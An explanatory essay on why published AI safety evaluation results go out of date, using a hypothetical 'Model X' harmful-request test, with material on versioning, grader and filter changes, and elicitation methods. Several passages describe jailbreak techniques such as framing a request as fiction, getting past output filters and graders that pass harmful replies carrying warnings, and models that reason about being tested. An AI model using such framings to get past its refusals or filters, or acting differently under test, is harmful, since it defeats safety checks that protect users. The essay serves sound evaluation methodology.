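# When AI Safety Results Go Out of Date: Changes in the Evaluation Tool and in the Model

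## What a published safety result describes

An AI safety evaluation tests how far an AI system causes or contributes to harm. An evaluator gives the system a set of inputs, judges the outputs against some standard and reports a number. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes these tests from capability tests, which measure what a model can do. A safety test measures whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Some inputs are requests for help with something dangerous, and others are innocent questions with a high risk of accident, such as one about the right dose of a drug. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

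Regulators, customers and journalists also quote the figures, often months later. By then the developer may have changed the system, or the evaluator may have changed the test, without renaming it. Whether an old figure still holds depends on what it originally measured.

In a hypothetical example, on 10 March 2026 an evaluator runs version 1.2 of a harmful-request test on a version of "Model X" identified by its date. The test consists of 1,000 requests that a model should not fulfil. The evaluator sends each request once through the developer's API (the interface other programs use to call the model), and a second language model grades the replies. Model X gives harmful responses to 20 requests, so the evaluator publishes a rate of 2%.

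### The parts of the tool and of the target

The 2% figure depends on both the evaluation tool and the target. The evaluation tool is everything that produces the score. The target is the AI system under test, which includes the model and the instructions, filters and other software it is delivered to users with. The tool and the target each have six parts that matter here, and a change in any one of them could change the figure.

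| Part | What it is | How a change could move the 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: tasks | The requests themselves | Replacing 100 requests that the model always refuses with 100 that it sometimes fulfils would raise the rate. |
| Tool: prompts | The wording around each request | Presenting a request as a scene from a novel might get past a refusal that the plain wording triggers. |
| Tool: scaffold | The software that lets a model use tools and work in steps during a test | A scaffold that pursues the same request over several steps would give the model more occasions to comply. |
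| Tool: grader | The person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure | A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 100 would produce about 10 of the 20 failures by itself. |
| Tool: scoring rule | The rule that turns the grader's verdicts into a result for each request | Sending each request five times and counting any harmful reply as a failure could take the rate to nearly 10%. |
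| Tool: statistical model | The method that turns those results into a headline rate and a margin of error | Weighting every type of harm equally would raise the rate if most failures fall in one small category. |
| Target: weights | The numbers that training has set inside the model | Further training could strengthen the model's refusals or wear them down. |
| Target: system prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message | An instruction to decline dangerous requests would probably lower the rate. |
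| Target: filters | Separate programs that block some inputs or outputs | A filter that catches half of the harmful replies would bring 20 failures down to 10. |
| Target: tools | Functions such as web search or running code | With web search, the model might find instructions that it could not supply from memory. |
| Target: sampling settings | Settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words | A higher temperature makes unlikely replies more frequent, and some of those are harmful. |
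| Target: serving | The provider, hardware and software that deliver the model | A server that cuts replies short may cut off the harmful part. |

The scoring rule's "nearly 10%" is an extreme case, which assumes that every attempt at every request has the same independent 2% chance of a harmful reply. The chance of at least one such reply in five attempts is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If Model X instead always fulfils the same 20 requests and always refuses the other 980, the figure for five attempts is still 2%. A single run cannot distinguish these two cases, but making each request five times would.

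A low failure rate is a reason to check the grader, because there are many harmless replies it could wrongly flag. The grader can also miss harmful replies. In its report on Anthropic's recommendations, Business Standard gives the example of an AI judge that passes a reply because it includes a warning, even though the reply also contains harmful information. According to the same report, Anthropic counts a simulated conversation as a failure if the model responds inappropriately at any point. A 2% failure rate per conversation is therefore not equivalent to a 2% rate per reply, even with the same grader.

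Whether software counts as part of the tool or the target depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is part of the tool when an evaluator uses it as a scaffold to test the underlying model, but part of the target when the evaluator is testing Claude Code as a product.

### How far set-up and access move a score

Much of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from capability tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs published benchmarks itself, examined each stage of the process, mainly using GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Popular software libraries for running this test use differently worded instructions and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%.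 With so few questions, that difference is within the noise, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

So wording probably matters little for a modern reasoning model on a simple test, but scaffolds matter a good deal more. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes bugs in real software, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

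The way evaluators access a model can also affect the results, and they have less control over it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies, keeping everything else constant, and found that every model's scores varied by host. Some hosts returned errors or empty replies. Others cut answers off below the advertised length limit. In one case the reasoning effort setting never reached the host, so the model performed alike on "low", "medium" and "high".

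Epoch counted failed calls as wrong answers in that experiment, which lowered the affected hosts' scores. On a harmful-request test, the same fault would make the model look safer, because an empty reply contains nothing harmful. If a tenth of the calls to Model X came back blank and the evaluator counted them as passes, the expected number of safety failures would fall from 20 to 18.

Readers can rarely trace such differences afterwards. Epoch AI reports on its benchmark results page that Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's own 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to settings but could not identify which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. A gap this large may be unusual, because Epoch also says, in its account of the benchmarking process, that developers'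 scores on GPQA-Diamond match independent runs.

In an example closer to safety, Anthropic tested the even-handedness of Claude Sonnet 5.5 both through the API and on claude.ai, its chat service. One measure was how often the model acknowledged other points of view. Through the API, Sonnet 5.5 did so in 41.4% of cases, slightly less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, at 45.7%. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly, Sonnet 5.5 did so more often than Sonnet 5, in 60.2% of cases compared with 52.9%. Whether Sonnet 5.5 improved on Sonnet 5 by this measure therefore depends on the configuration.

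### Snapshots, aliases and product names

To test Model X, the evaluator had to enter an identifier for it in the test software. This could be a snapshot, which is meant to denote one fixed version (such as `model-x-20260202`), or an alias, which the provider can redirect to newer versions (such as `model-x`). A result reported under the alias may describe weights that the alias no longer points to.

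A model's name does not reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates from the next generation on, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but denotes a single snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 June 2026 records an update to the "`chat-latest` snapshot", but `chat-latest` functions as an alias because it points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses.

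In documentation from 2025, Anthropic said that it typically redirected aliases within a week of a new release. For Claude, an evaluator can easily record on the day of the test which version was tested, because Anthropic's *Get a Model* documents a request that returns the model ID behind an alias.

Even a snapshot does not fix everything that affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. Safety classifiers are filters, so a change to them that may be minor for a programmer who wants tidy code could be the change that matters most for a test that counts harmful replies.

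A product name is even less specific, because it identifies neither the version nor the configuration. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* notes that Claude Fable 5.1 works at high effort by default in Claude Code and at medium effort in Claude Cowork, so two people who both "use Fable 5.1" may be using different settings without having chosen them. Two product names can also refer to the same model. The blogger thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A low rate of harmful replies from Fable on questions about pathogens would therefore be weak evidence of how Mythos responds to them.

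### The result in full

A statement of the Model X result that a later reader could use needs five indices: the property, the target configuration, the tool version, the date and the uncertainty. Written out, it runs:

> On 10 March 2026 an evaluator sent 1,000 harmful requests, once each, to the snapshot `model-x-20260202` through the developer's API, with no system prompt, no tools, and the default filters and sampling settings. The evaluator used version 1.2 of the test and its matching grader, which classed 20 replies as harmful (2.0%, 95% confidence interval 1.3% to 3.1%).

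The property is the share of these requests that gets a harmful reply on one attempt. The interval, calculated with Wilson's method (a standard one for proportions), treats the 1,000 requests as independent draws from a larger pool of similar requests. It accounts only for chance in which requests were drawn. The true rate could fall well outside the interval if the grader is biased or if the formula counts near-duplicate requests as independent.

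The shortened statement "Model X gives harmful answers 2% of the time" names the product instead of the tested configuration, so it seems to cover the chat app too, which has its own system prompt and perhaps other filters. In its guidance on evaluation design, Anthropic warns against this step, saying that an evaluator who wants to judge the risk of a consumer chatbot should not test it through the API. The shortened statement also uses the present tense instead of giving the test date. It omits the test version and the interval, so a reader can't tell whether a later result of 2.6% would indicate a real change.

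The words "of the time" are the most misleading part of the short sentence, because they suggest that the 2% is a share of all conversations. The evaluator counted harmful replies only among requests written to elicit them. Such requests are presumably a small minority in ordinary use, so the rate over all conversations should be far lower than 2%. An attacker who keeps rephrasing a request, however, may have a far higher chance of eventually succeeding.

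In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) compares safety evaluations to laboratory experiments, which can be sound and still not support the broader claims drawn from them. She gives the example of a model that spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help a user whose own experiment has failed, though the two skills may overlap.

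The evidence is mixed on how well test scores carry over to real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reason a great deal about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This surprised OpenAI, since one might expect models to behave best when they know they are being tested. But models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. On that evidence, a test may rank models usefully but get the rate wrong, and the short sentence about Model X gives a rate.

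Anthropic writes that when a developer calls a new model "safer than its predecessor", the phrase means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". This comparison involves two results, each with its own five indices, and the difference between them is evidence about the models only if the tool and the rest of the configuration were the same for both.

Even then, the improvement may be noise. Suppose that Model X's predecessor gave 30 harmful replies on the same test, a rate of 3%. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the improvement that runs from 0.4 percentage points worse to 2.4 points better. An announcement could truthfully say that harmful replies fell by a third, even though the data are compatible with no improvement. Anthropic's post therefore also recommends, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*,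 that developers report the statistical uncertainty of a score and document the configuration well enough for others to reproduce it.

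## Old, stale, superseded and wrong results

Six months after the Model X test, a journalist finds the 2% figure and wants to know whether she can still use it. She can't tell from the test date alone, because the system may have changed since March, someone may have measured it again, or the evaluator may have found a mistake. People call results "outdated" in all of these cases, but what she can write depends on which one applies.

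### Five conditions

A result is *old but current* when time has passed and there is evidence that it still describes the system the reader is asking about. Suppose a company still sends requests to `model-x-20260202` eighteen months after the test, with the same settings, and the developer confirms that its filters have not changed. For that company, 2% is still a good estimate. But Model X has since had three successors, and most people who say "Model X" mean the newest, so the figure may be useless to them.

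A result is *stale* when nobody has shown that it still describes the current system. If the developer replaced its safety filter on 12 March, two days after the test, the figure went stale that day, even if the new filter lets through the same 20 replies. A stale figure may well be correct, but someone would have to check it against the current system to know.

A result is *expired* when its publisher has declared it unfit for claims about the present. If the evaluator announces in March that the figure lapses after six months, it expires on 10 September, even if Model X is unchanged and a new run would give 2% again. A figure from an organisation that has closed down can never expire, however misleading it becomes, because nobody is left to declare it expired.

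A result is *superseded* when a newer measurement of the same property exists, but it can be hard to say what counts as the same property. In April 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network for testing attacks on industrial systems. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) under the same name. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, note that this checkpoint was the first model to solve both of AISI's cyber ranges, including Cooling Tower. The later result supersedes the earlier one for a reader who asks about "Mythos Preview", but the April result still stands for the earlier checkpoint, which the later run did not test.

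New measurements can also make an estimate unsafe to use for forecasts without providing a replacement. In May 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed the trend it had estimated earlier for cyber capabilities. AISI could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

A result is *withdrawn* when it was wrong at publication and the publisher has retracted it. If the evaluator discovers that the grader skipped long replies and counted them as harmless, then the 2% was already wrong on 10 March. A figure that came out low because the testers used weak methods is a harder case. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe one from cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error)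 in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt. The 5% was an accurate measurement of GPT-4 Turbo in the original set-up, so there were no grounds for retracting it, but it is superseded as an estimate of what the model could do.

The conditions can overlap, since an evaluator may declare a figure expired because a newer one exists. The journalist mainly needs to distinguish withdrawn results from all the others. She can quote a stale, expired or superseded figure as history if she gives its date, but giving the date does not fix a withdrawn figure.

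### How a true result becomes a false sentence

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) describes part of the problem as grammatical. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" is a dated observation, while "Large language models achieve 68%" uses the same number to make a claim about a population that keeps changing.

The same applies to Model X. The full statement of the result is about what happened on 10 March, so later events can't change whether it is true. The short present-tense version refers to the March system in March but to the September system by September, so it can become false even if nobody edits it and the experiment had no flaws.

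Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show why more data of the same kind would not help. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Reynolds applies the puzzle to test questions, but it suits dates even better, because developers often change their products, while we have no reason to expect emeralds to change colour. The 1,000 replies from Model X fit a constant rate of 2%, but they also fit a rate that rises from 2% to 6% after the next filter update. Extending the March result to September requires evidence about what happened in between, which a larger sample from March would not provide.

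Iacono uses the term *claim currency* for the extent to which a conclusion still has adequate support after changes in the model, the tools or the systems around them. It applies to individual claims rather than whole papers, so one paper can contain a claim that lapses in a month and another that holds for years.

Papers often state their conclusions without a date. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to classify 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could analyse gave the date of the evaluation, so readers of most of these papers cannot tell from the text when the models were tested.

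### Iacono's audit of 40 records

Iacono also measured how old the tested models were when the results came out. The audit covers 40 records published between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026 that each tested at least one named generative model: 25 journal articles, 14 preprints and one report from an AI laboratory. For each record, Iacono counted the days from the public release of the newest model tested to the record's publication.

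The median was 281 days, or about nine months. The middle half of the records fell between 75 and 478 days, and the full range was 11 to 939. Journal articles had a median of 395 days and preprints 56. Slow peer review explains some of this, but the newest models tested in three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 were already roughly 455 to 722 days old.

In 35 of the 40 records, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor. Only seven records gave a dated snapshot or an equally precise identifier. Three records clearly updated their evidence by rerunning some or all of the evaluation on a successor, and a fourth added a later model without presenting it as an update.

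A result can identify the exact model version tested and still be old. One of the preprints from 15 July named its snapshot exactly, `o3-2025-04-16`, which was 455 days old. Another preprint tested a model only 11 days after release but did not fix the version served or give exact query dates. Readers can date the o3 result and discount it accordingly, but the fresher result will be harder to interpret in a year.

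Iacono chose the 40 records to cover a wide range of tasks, so we can't tell from these numbers how common any of the problems is. One person coded all the records, with no second coder to check the work, and used a chatbot to find candidate records and help with the calculations. The records deal mostly with medicine, education and programming, so the medians may not carry over to safety tests. Dating each record by its newest model can also hide an older main experiment. Despite its title, the audit doesn't estimate a half-life or any other rate of decay.

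Gringras and Salahshoor's much larger study supports the general picture with a different measure. They compared each paper's model with the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That may overstate the lag, because they had to estimate most of the evaluation dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. They also warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", because an old model may have given the same answer that a new one would.

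### Three distances and four types of claim

The paper calls the number of days that Iacono counted *calendar distance*. It also describes two distances that the audit did not measure. *Generational distance* is the number and scale of the releases that have followed the tested model. Two models may both be 200 days old, but one may have had a single minor update and the other three major successors. *System distance* covers changes around the model, such as changes to its tools, reasoning effort, memory and routing. Iacono's example of routing is Claude Fable 5, where a request that triggered a safeguard could go to a different model, Opus 4.8.

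System distance may matter most for a harmful-request test. If Model X's developer introduced that kind of routing the day after the test, another model might now answer the requests used in the test, even though only one day had passed and there was no new generation.

How much these changes matter depends on the claim. Iacono sorts claims into four types by how sensitive they are likely to be to change. The examples here apply the four types to Model X.

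| Type of claim | Likely sensitivity, according to Iacono | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | High after a major successor or a material change in the test set-up | "Model X refuses more harmful requests than any rival." |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | High when the product, access route, policy or test set-up changes | "Model X gives harmful replies to 2% of these requests." |
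| Error patterns and mechanisms | Variable, because a pattern may persist when the score changes | "Model X fails most often when a request is framed as fiction." |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often lower, though the model still matters | "Users rephrase a request less often after a refusal that gives reasons." |

One record in the audit shows why the last type can still hold after its model is replaced. It reported students' views of a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a model family about 758 days old by then. The authors used GPT-5 to polish their prose but not to repeat any of the study. A better model might have changed the students' views if they were about wrong answers, but perhaps not much if they were about fairness or privacy.

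Iacono's four types are a proposal, and it is an open question whether different reviewers would sort claims the same way. The scheme also puts claims that AI "can" do something in the same row as claims that it "cannot", with the same high sensitivity. The two probably deserve separate treatment, because they age in different ways for a fixed model.

### Why "can" and "cannot" claims age differently

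The argument for the difference has four premises:

1. If a configuration produced some behaviour in a test, then that configuration can produce it.
2. Nothing that happens later changes what a fixed configuration did in the test.
3. If testers did not get the behaviour, they have shown only that the methods they tried, with the effort they spent, did not produce it.
4. People go on finding new methods, and some of these get unchanged models to do things that they had failed to do before.

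A claim that a fixed configuration can do something keeps its support indefinitely, but a claim that it cannot do something loses support as methods improve, even if the tool and the target model stay the same.

The Model X result contains both kinds. The 20 harmful replies show that the snapshot can answer those 20 requests harmfully, and this will remain true as long as the grader judged them correctly. The other 980 requests were each tried once, in plain wording, and didn't produce a harmful reply. Someone may later find a phrasing that works on 100 of them. The old phrasings would still be available, so new methods can raise the share of requests for which people can get a harmful reply from this snapshot, but can't lower it. As that share rises, 2% will underestimate it by more.

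Researchers often point out that failed attempts prove little. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) recommended testing for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this point commonplace and adds that a claim that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the effort put into asking it to.

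The commonplace can be taken too far, as Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a model's rate of harmful replies is either 1% or 0.5%, and a test of 520 independent prompts finds none. The probability of that result is 0.99⁵²⁰ at the higher rate and 0.995⁵²⁰ at the lower one. The result is nearly 14 times as probable at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate and barely distinguishes them.

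Kaur's calculation concerns how often a given procedure produces harm. Kaur finds that a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is incapable of a harmful output under *any* procedure, however many prompts the evaluator sends, whereas a harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of one. A clean test can still firmly support a claim about the procedure that the evaluator used. If someone later invents a better attack, that claim is unaffected, but the broader claim that no procedure would produce harm becomes weaker.

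### How much better methods gain from unchanged models

Only the fourth premise depends on how technology develops. If new methods rarely got better performance from old models, claims that a model "cannot" do something would go out of date slowly. In 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* observed that researchers knew of only a few natural cases in which a model had an ability that testers failed to bring out.

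McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, letting them process far more tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt than usual. They also let models summarise earlier work to free up memory and submit up to 999 answers, counting a task as solved if any answer was correct. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens raised them by 11.9 points.

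The gains were small on some benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, nearly doubling the usual maximum budget added only 0.3 points. Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam depended on feedback that a real user might not have. Models gained 15.5 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, compared with 8.3 when it did not.

How much a larger token budget improves results seems to depend on how generous the original budget was. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. But when McFadyen and colleagues went from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, one of their software benchmarks, performance rose by only 1.3 points. A claim that a model "cannot" do something should therefore last longer if the evaluator searched hard and found nothing than if it came from a quick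 test.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost just around $10. Older models gained less from the larger budgets than newer ones, and on FrontierMath, too, the two oldest models levelled off sooner. Claims that an old model cannot do something may therefore be less likely to be overturned by a larger budget, although a different method might still show that it can.

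### Old open weights under new methods

The cleanest way to test the fourth premise is to try something new on weights that have not changed for a long time. Researchers can do this with open models, such as the *Pythia* (2023) suite, because anyone can store the weights. In July 2024, fifteen months after Pythia's publication, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported results for models given up to 10,000 tries at each problem. With a single try, the tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. With 10,000 tries, it found a correct answer at least once for 57% of them.

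That is a huge gain, but it doesn't show that the model had learned most of the mathematics. Many MATH problems have short answers, so some of the successes may be lucky guesses. A user would also need a way to pick the right answer out of 10,000. That is easy for an attacker trying to break into a computer, because each program either works or doesn't. It is much harder for someone with 10,000 recipes for a dangerous chemical.

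One "cannot" result in the same study held up. No Pythia model solved any of the programming problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 tries. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Repeated sampling helps only when a model has some chance of producing a correct answer, and for these problems that chance was apparently close to zero.

Newer experiments agree with the MATH result, using far fewer attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model from 2024. The researchers took 29 school mathematics problems that the original model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after further training. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each problem. It solved all 29 at least once, and a single random sample was correct 23.5% of the time, so the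 original failures came largely from always choosing the most probable token.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) introduced a new way of sampling from a model without training it. On mathematics, coding and science questions, the unchanged models performed about as well as versions trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Only one final answer per problem was scored, so luck over many submissions does not explain the result. An evaluator who had tested the same weights before this method existed could have done everything properly and still underestimated them.

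So the fourth premise holds often enough to matter, although CodeContests shows that it doesn't hold everywhere. Most of this evidence concerns mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. These studies provide less clear evidence of how far new methods raise the rate of harmful replies to written requests.

Once a provider retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can run such a test on it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) mentions this problem as a reason to use open weights. The paper repeats, on 41 open models, an earlier study of whether language models track what a character in a story knows. If a provider retires Model X and deletes the weights, the 20 harmful replies will still be on record, but nobody will be able to try a new method on the other 980 requests.

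Some claims that a model cannot do something hardly age, because they rest on the model's architecture and training data rather than on a failed search for the ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that cannot process audio however it is prompted. The paper adds that such arguments get harder to make as systems become more autonomous, since a system might acquire the missing tool by itself.

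When a claim rests on a search, someone has to decide when to stop searching. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests searching about as hard as a motivated attacker would, but concedes that there is no clear boundary. It also warns that a technique discovered after release may show that the developer released the model with too few safeguards.

### When a new filter defeats a "can" claim

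One might object that "can" claims go out of date too. Suppose "Model X can produce these replies" was true in March, but in April the developer adds a filter that blocks all 20 of the harmful replies. A customer who then tries the same requests gets none of them, so the "can" claim seems to have gone out of date faster than any "cannot" claim.

The objection holds for claims about the deployed system, because the filters are part of that system. The March test showed what the snapshot did with the March filters, but customers in April are using a different configuration, and someone has to test that configuration to know what it does.

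A claim about what the weights can do still holds after the developer adds an output filter, because the model can still generate the harmful replies that the filter keeps from the customer. This matters if people can reach the same weights another way, such as through a second product with looser safeguards or a stolen copy, or if the developer later removes the filter because it blocks too many harmless replies. If a report says only "Model X can", readers can't tell whether the claim is about the weights or the product.

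Adding the filter also creates a new "cannot" claim, that customers can no longer obtain these replies. The evidence is that the old requests now fail, and perhaps that the developer tried other ways round the filter and found none that worked. This is still a failed search, and the claim will weaken as people find new ways to get past filters. If someone gets one of the 20 replies through in June, the April claim was too strong from the start, even though neither the filter nor the model has changed since.

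## When the evaluation tool changes

The 2% for Model X came from version 1.2 of the harmful-request test. Suppose that in September the evaluator releases version 2.0, which presents each request twice, once plainly and once as a scene from a novel, and counts a failure if either wording gets a harmful reply. The developer has meanwhile released a successor, Model Y. The evaluator runs version 2.0 on Model Y, finds harmful replies to 40 of the 1,000 requests and publishes a rate of 4%. A reader who remembers the 2% from March concludes that Model Y is twice as harmful as Model X.

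That reader has seen only two of the four numbers that matter:

| | Model X (old) | Model Y (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.2 (old) | 2% | 1% |
| Version 2.0 (new) | 6% | 4% |

Model Y gives fewer harmful replies than Model X under both versions of the tool. The reader went wrong by comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one, because those cells differ in both the tool version and the model.

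If S(tool, model) stands for the score, the difference between those two cells splits into two parts:

S(2.0, Y) − S(1.2, X) = [S(2.0, X) − S(1.2, X)] + [S(2.0, Y) − S(2.0, X)]

The first bracket is the effect of switching to the new tool on the old model's score, 6 − 2 = +4 points. The second is the effect of switching to the new model under the new tool, 4 − 6 = −2 points. They add up to the 2-point rise that looked like a doubling of harm.

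The evaluator could also divide the difference using the top right cell, which gives a model effect of −1 point under the old tool and a tool effect of +3 points on the new model. The total is the same, but the parts differ because the fictional wording catches 40 more requests with Model X and only 30 more with Model Y.

For the same reason, no single rule can reliably convert scores between the versions. Someone who has both scores for Model X might decide that version 2.0 triples the failure rate and convert Model Y's old 1% to 3%, while someone else might decide that it adds four points and get 5%. Model Y's measured rate on version 2.0 is 4%. Both conversions assume that the new tool affects every model alike, but the fictional wording adds failures only for a model that refuses the plain request and complies with the story. A stricter grader would also affect models unevenly. If it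 started counting harmful replies that carry a warning as failures, the models that give the most such replies would gain the most failures.

Sampling noise makes this comparison uncertain, as it did the one between Model X and its predecessor. The 95% interval for Model Y's improvement is 0.1 to 3.9 points under version 2.0 and -0.1 to 2.1 points under version 1.2. These intervals treat the runs as independent. Because both models received the same requests, the evaluator can usually narrow the intervals by comparing the models request by request.

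### What Inspect Evals' version numbers mean

Changes to the tasks, prompts or scaffold can change what the model does, so results from before and after may not be comparable. A new grader or scoring rule changes how the model's behavior is scored, and a new statistical model changes the headline figure that the evaluator calculates from those scores. Changes to the documentation, or to the commands that start a test, should not affect the results.

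The labels "1.2" and "2.0" don't tell a reader which kind of change happened. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes a scheme that does. Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 tests for Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, and each test has a version made up of a number, N, and a letter, X. The scheme works as follows:

1. A new test starts at 1-A.
2. The maintainers raise N when a change could make scores for the same model incomparable. Examples are a bug fix that affects results, new scoring logic, a changed dataset, different prompt wording, or a parameter that influences the model's behaviour. Version 3-D then becomes 4-D.
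3. They raise X when a change could break the way people run the test. If the option `max_toks` becomes `max_tokens`, old commands fail. If the test gains a new option called `shuffle`, commands that use it fail on older versions. Version 3-D then becomes 3-E.
4. One change can raise both parts, as from 1-C to 2-D. Neither part ever goes back, so the letter does not return to A when N rises.
5. The maintainers record each new version in the test's changelog.

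Only N matters to someone comparing scores. Results from 3-A and 3-B are comparable, while results from 3-B and 4-B may not be.

The software package that contains the tests has its own three-part version number, but this number doesn't reliably show whether scores from different versions are comparable. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, a fix to a test's scorer is a "patch", the smallest kind of release, even though it could change every score on that test, while removing a test is a "major" change, even though it doesn't affect scores on the other tests.

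Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains what to do when N differs, using the example of MLE-Bench, a test made up of machine-learning competitions. A user runs OpenAI's GPT-4o at version 3-A, upgrades the software and runs GPT-5 at version 4-B. The user sees in the log that N has gone from 3 to 4, and learns from the changelog that the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. More time may lead to better submissions, so the new limit could explain some or all of GPT-5's higher score. The user can then either *backfill*, by running GPT-4o again on the new version, or *freeze* the test, by installing the old version and running GPT-5 on that.

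The guide gives illustrative figures for all four combinations of model and tool version. GPT-4o makes a valid submission in 90.9% of cases at version 3-A, and GPT-5 does so in 95.5% at version 4-B, a rise of 4.6 points. With backfilling, GPT-4o scores 92.0% at version 4-B, so 1.1 points of the rise come from the tool and 3.5 from the model. With freezing, GPT-5 scores 94.0% at version 3-A, which makes the model effect 3.1 points. The standard errors are between 4 and 7 points, and the guide recommends treating differences within about two standard errors as noise, so none of these differences would count as a finding in a real run.

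A tool change can affect one of a test's scores but not another. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* reports GPT-4o's results on both versions of MLE-Bench. The share of valid submissions was 90.9% each time, but the share that would have won a medal rose from 18.2% to 31.8%. The guide attributes the higher scores to the longer time limit. That is plausible, but the rise in the medal share is only about one standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance.

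The scheme depends on the maintainers noticing that a change matters, and it covers only what they control. If the test calls its grader model through an alias, the provider can point the alias to a different model while N stays the same. The guide's rule that two logs with the same N are comparable therefore holds only if the user has also fixed the grader and the other settings.

### Repairs, from the cheapest to the most expensive

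If only the statistical model has changed, the evaluator can recalculate the old results from the stored verdicts without running anything. The evaluator can do the same if tasks have been removed, by leaving them out of the old results.

If the grader has changed, the evaluator can regrade stored transcripts. For Model X, this means running the new grader on the 1,000 replies from March. Because the replies are identical, any difference in the rate comes from the graders. Regrading requires the full replies, and it doesn't help if the change would have altered the replies themselves. For example, Model X never saw the fictional wording of version 2.0 in March, so there are no March replies to that wording to grade. If the scoring rule has changed, regrading works only if the evaluator stored enough replies. Five replies per request are enough to work out the failure rate for a single attempt,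 but the rate for five attempts can't be worked out from one reply per request.

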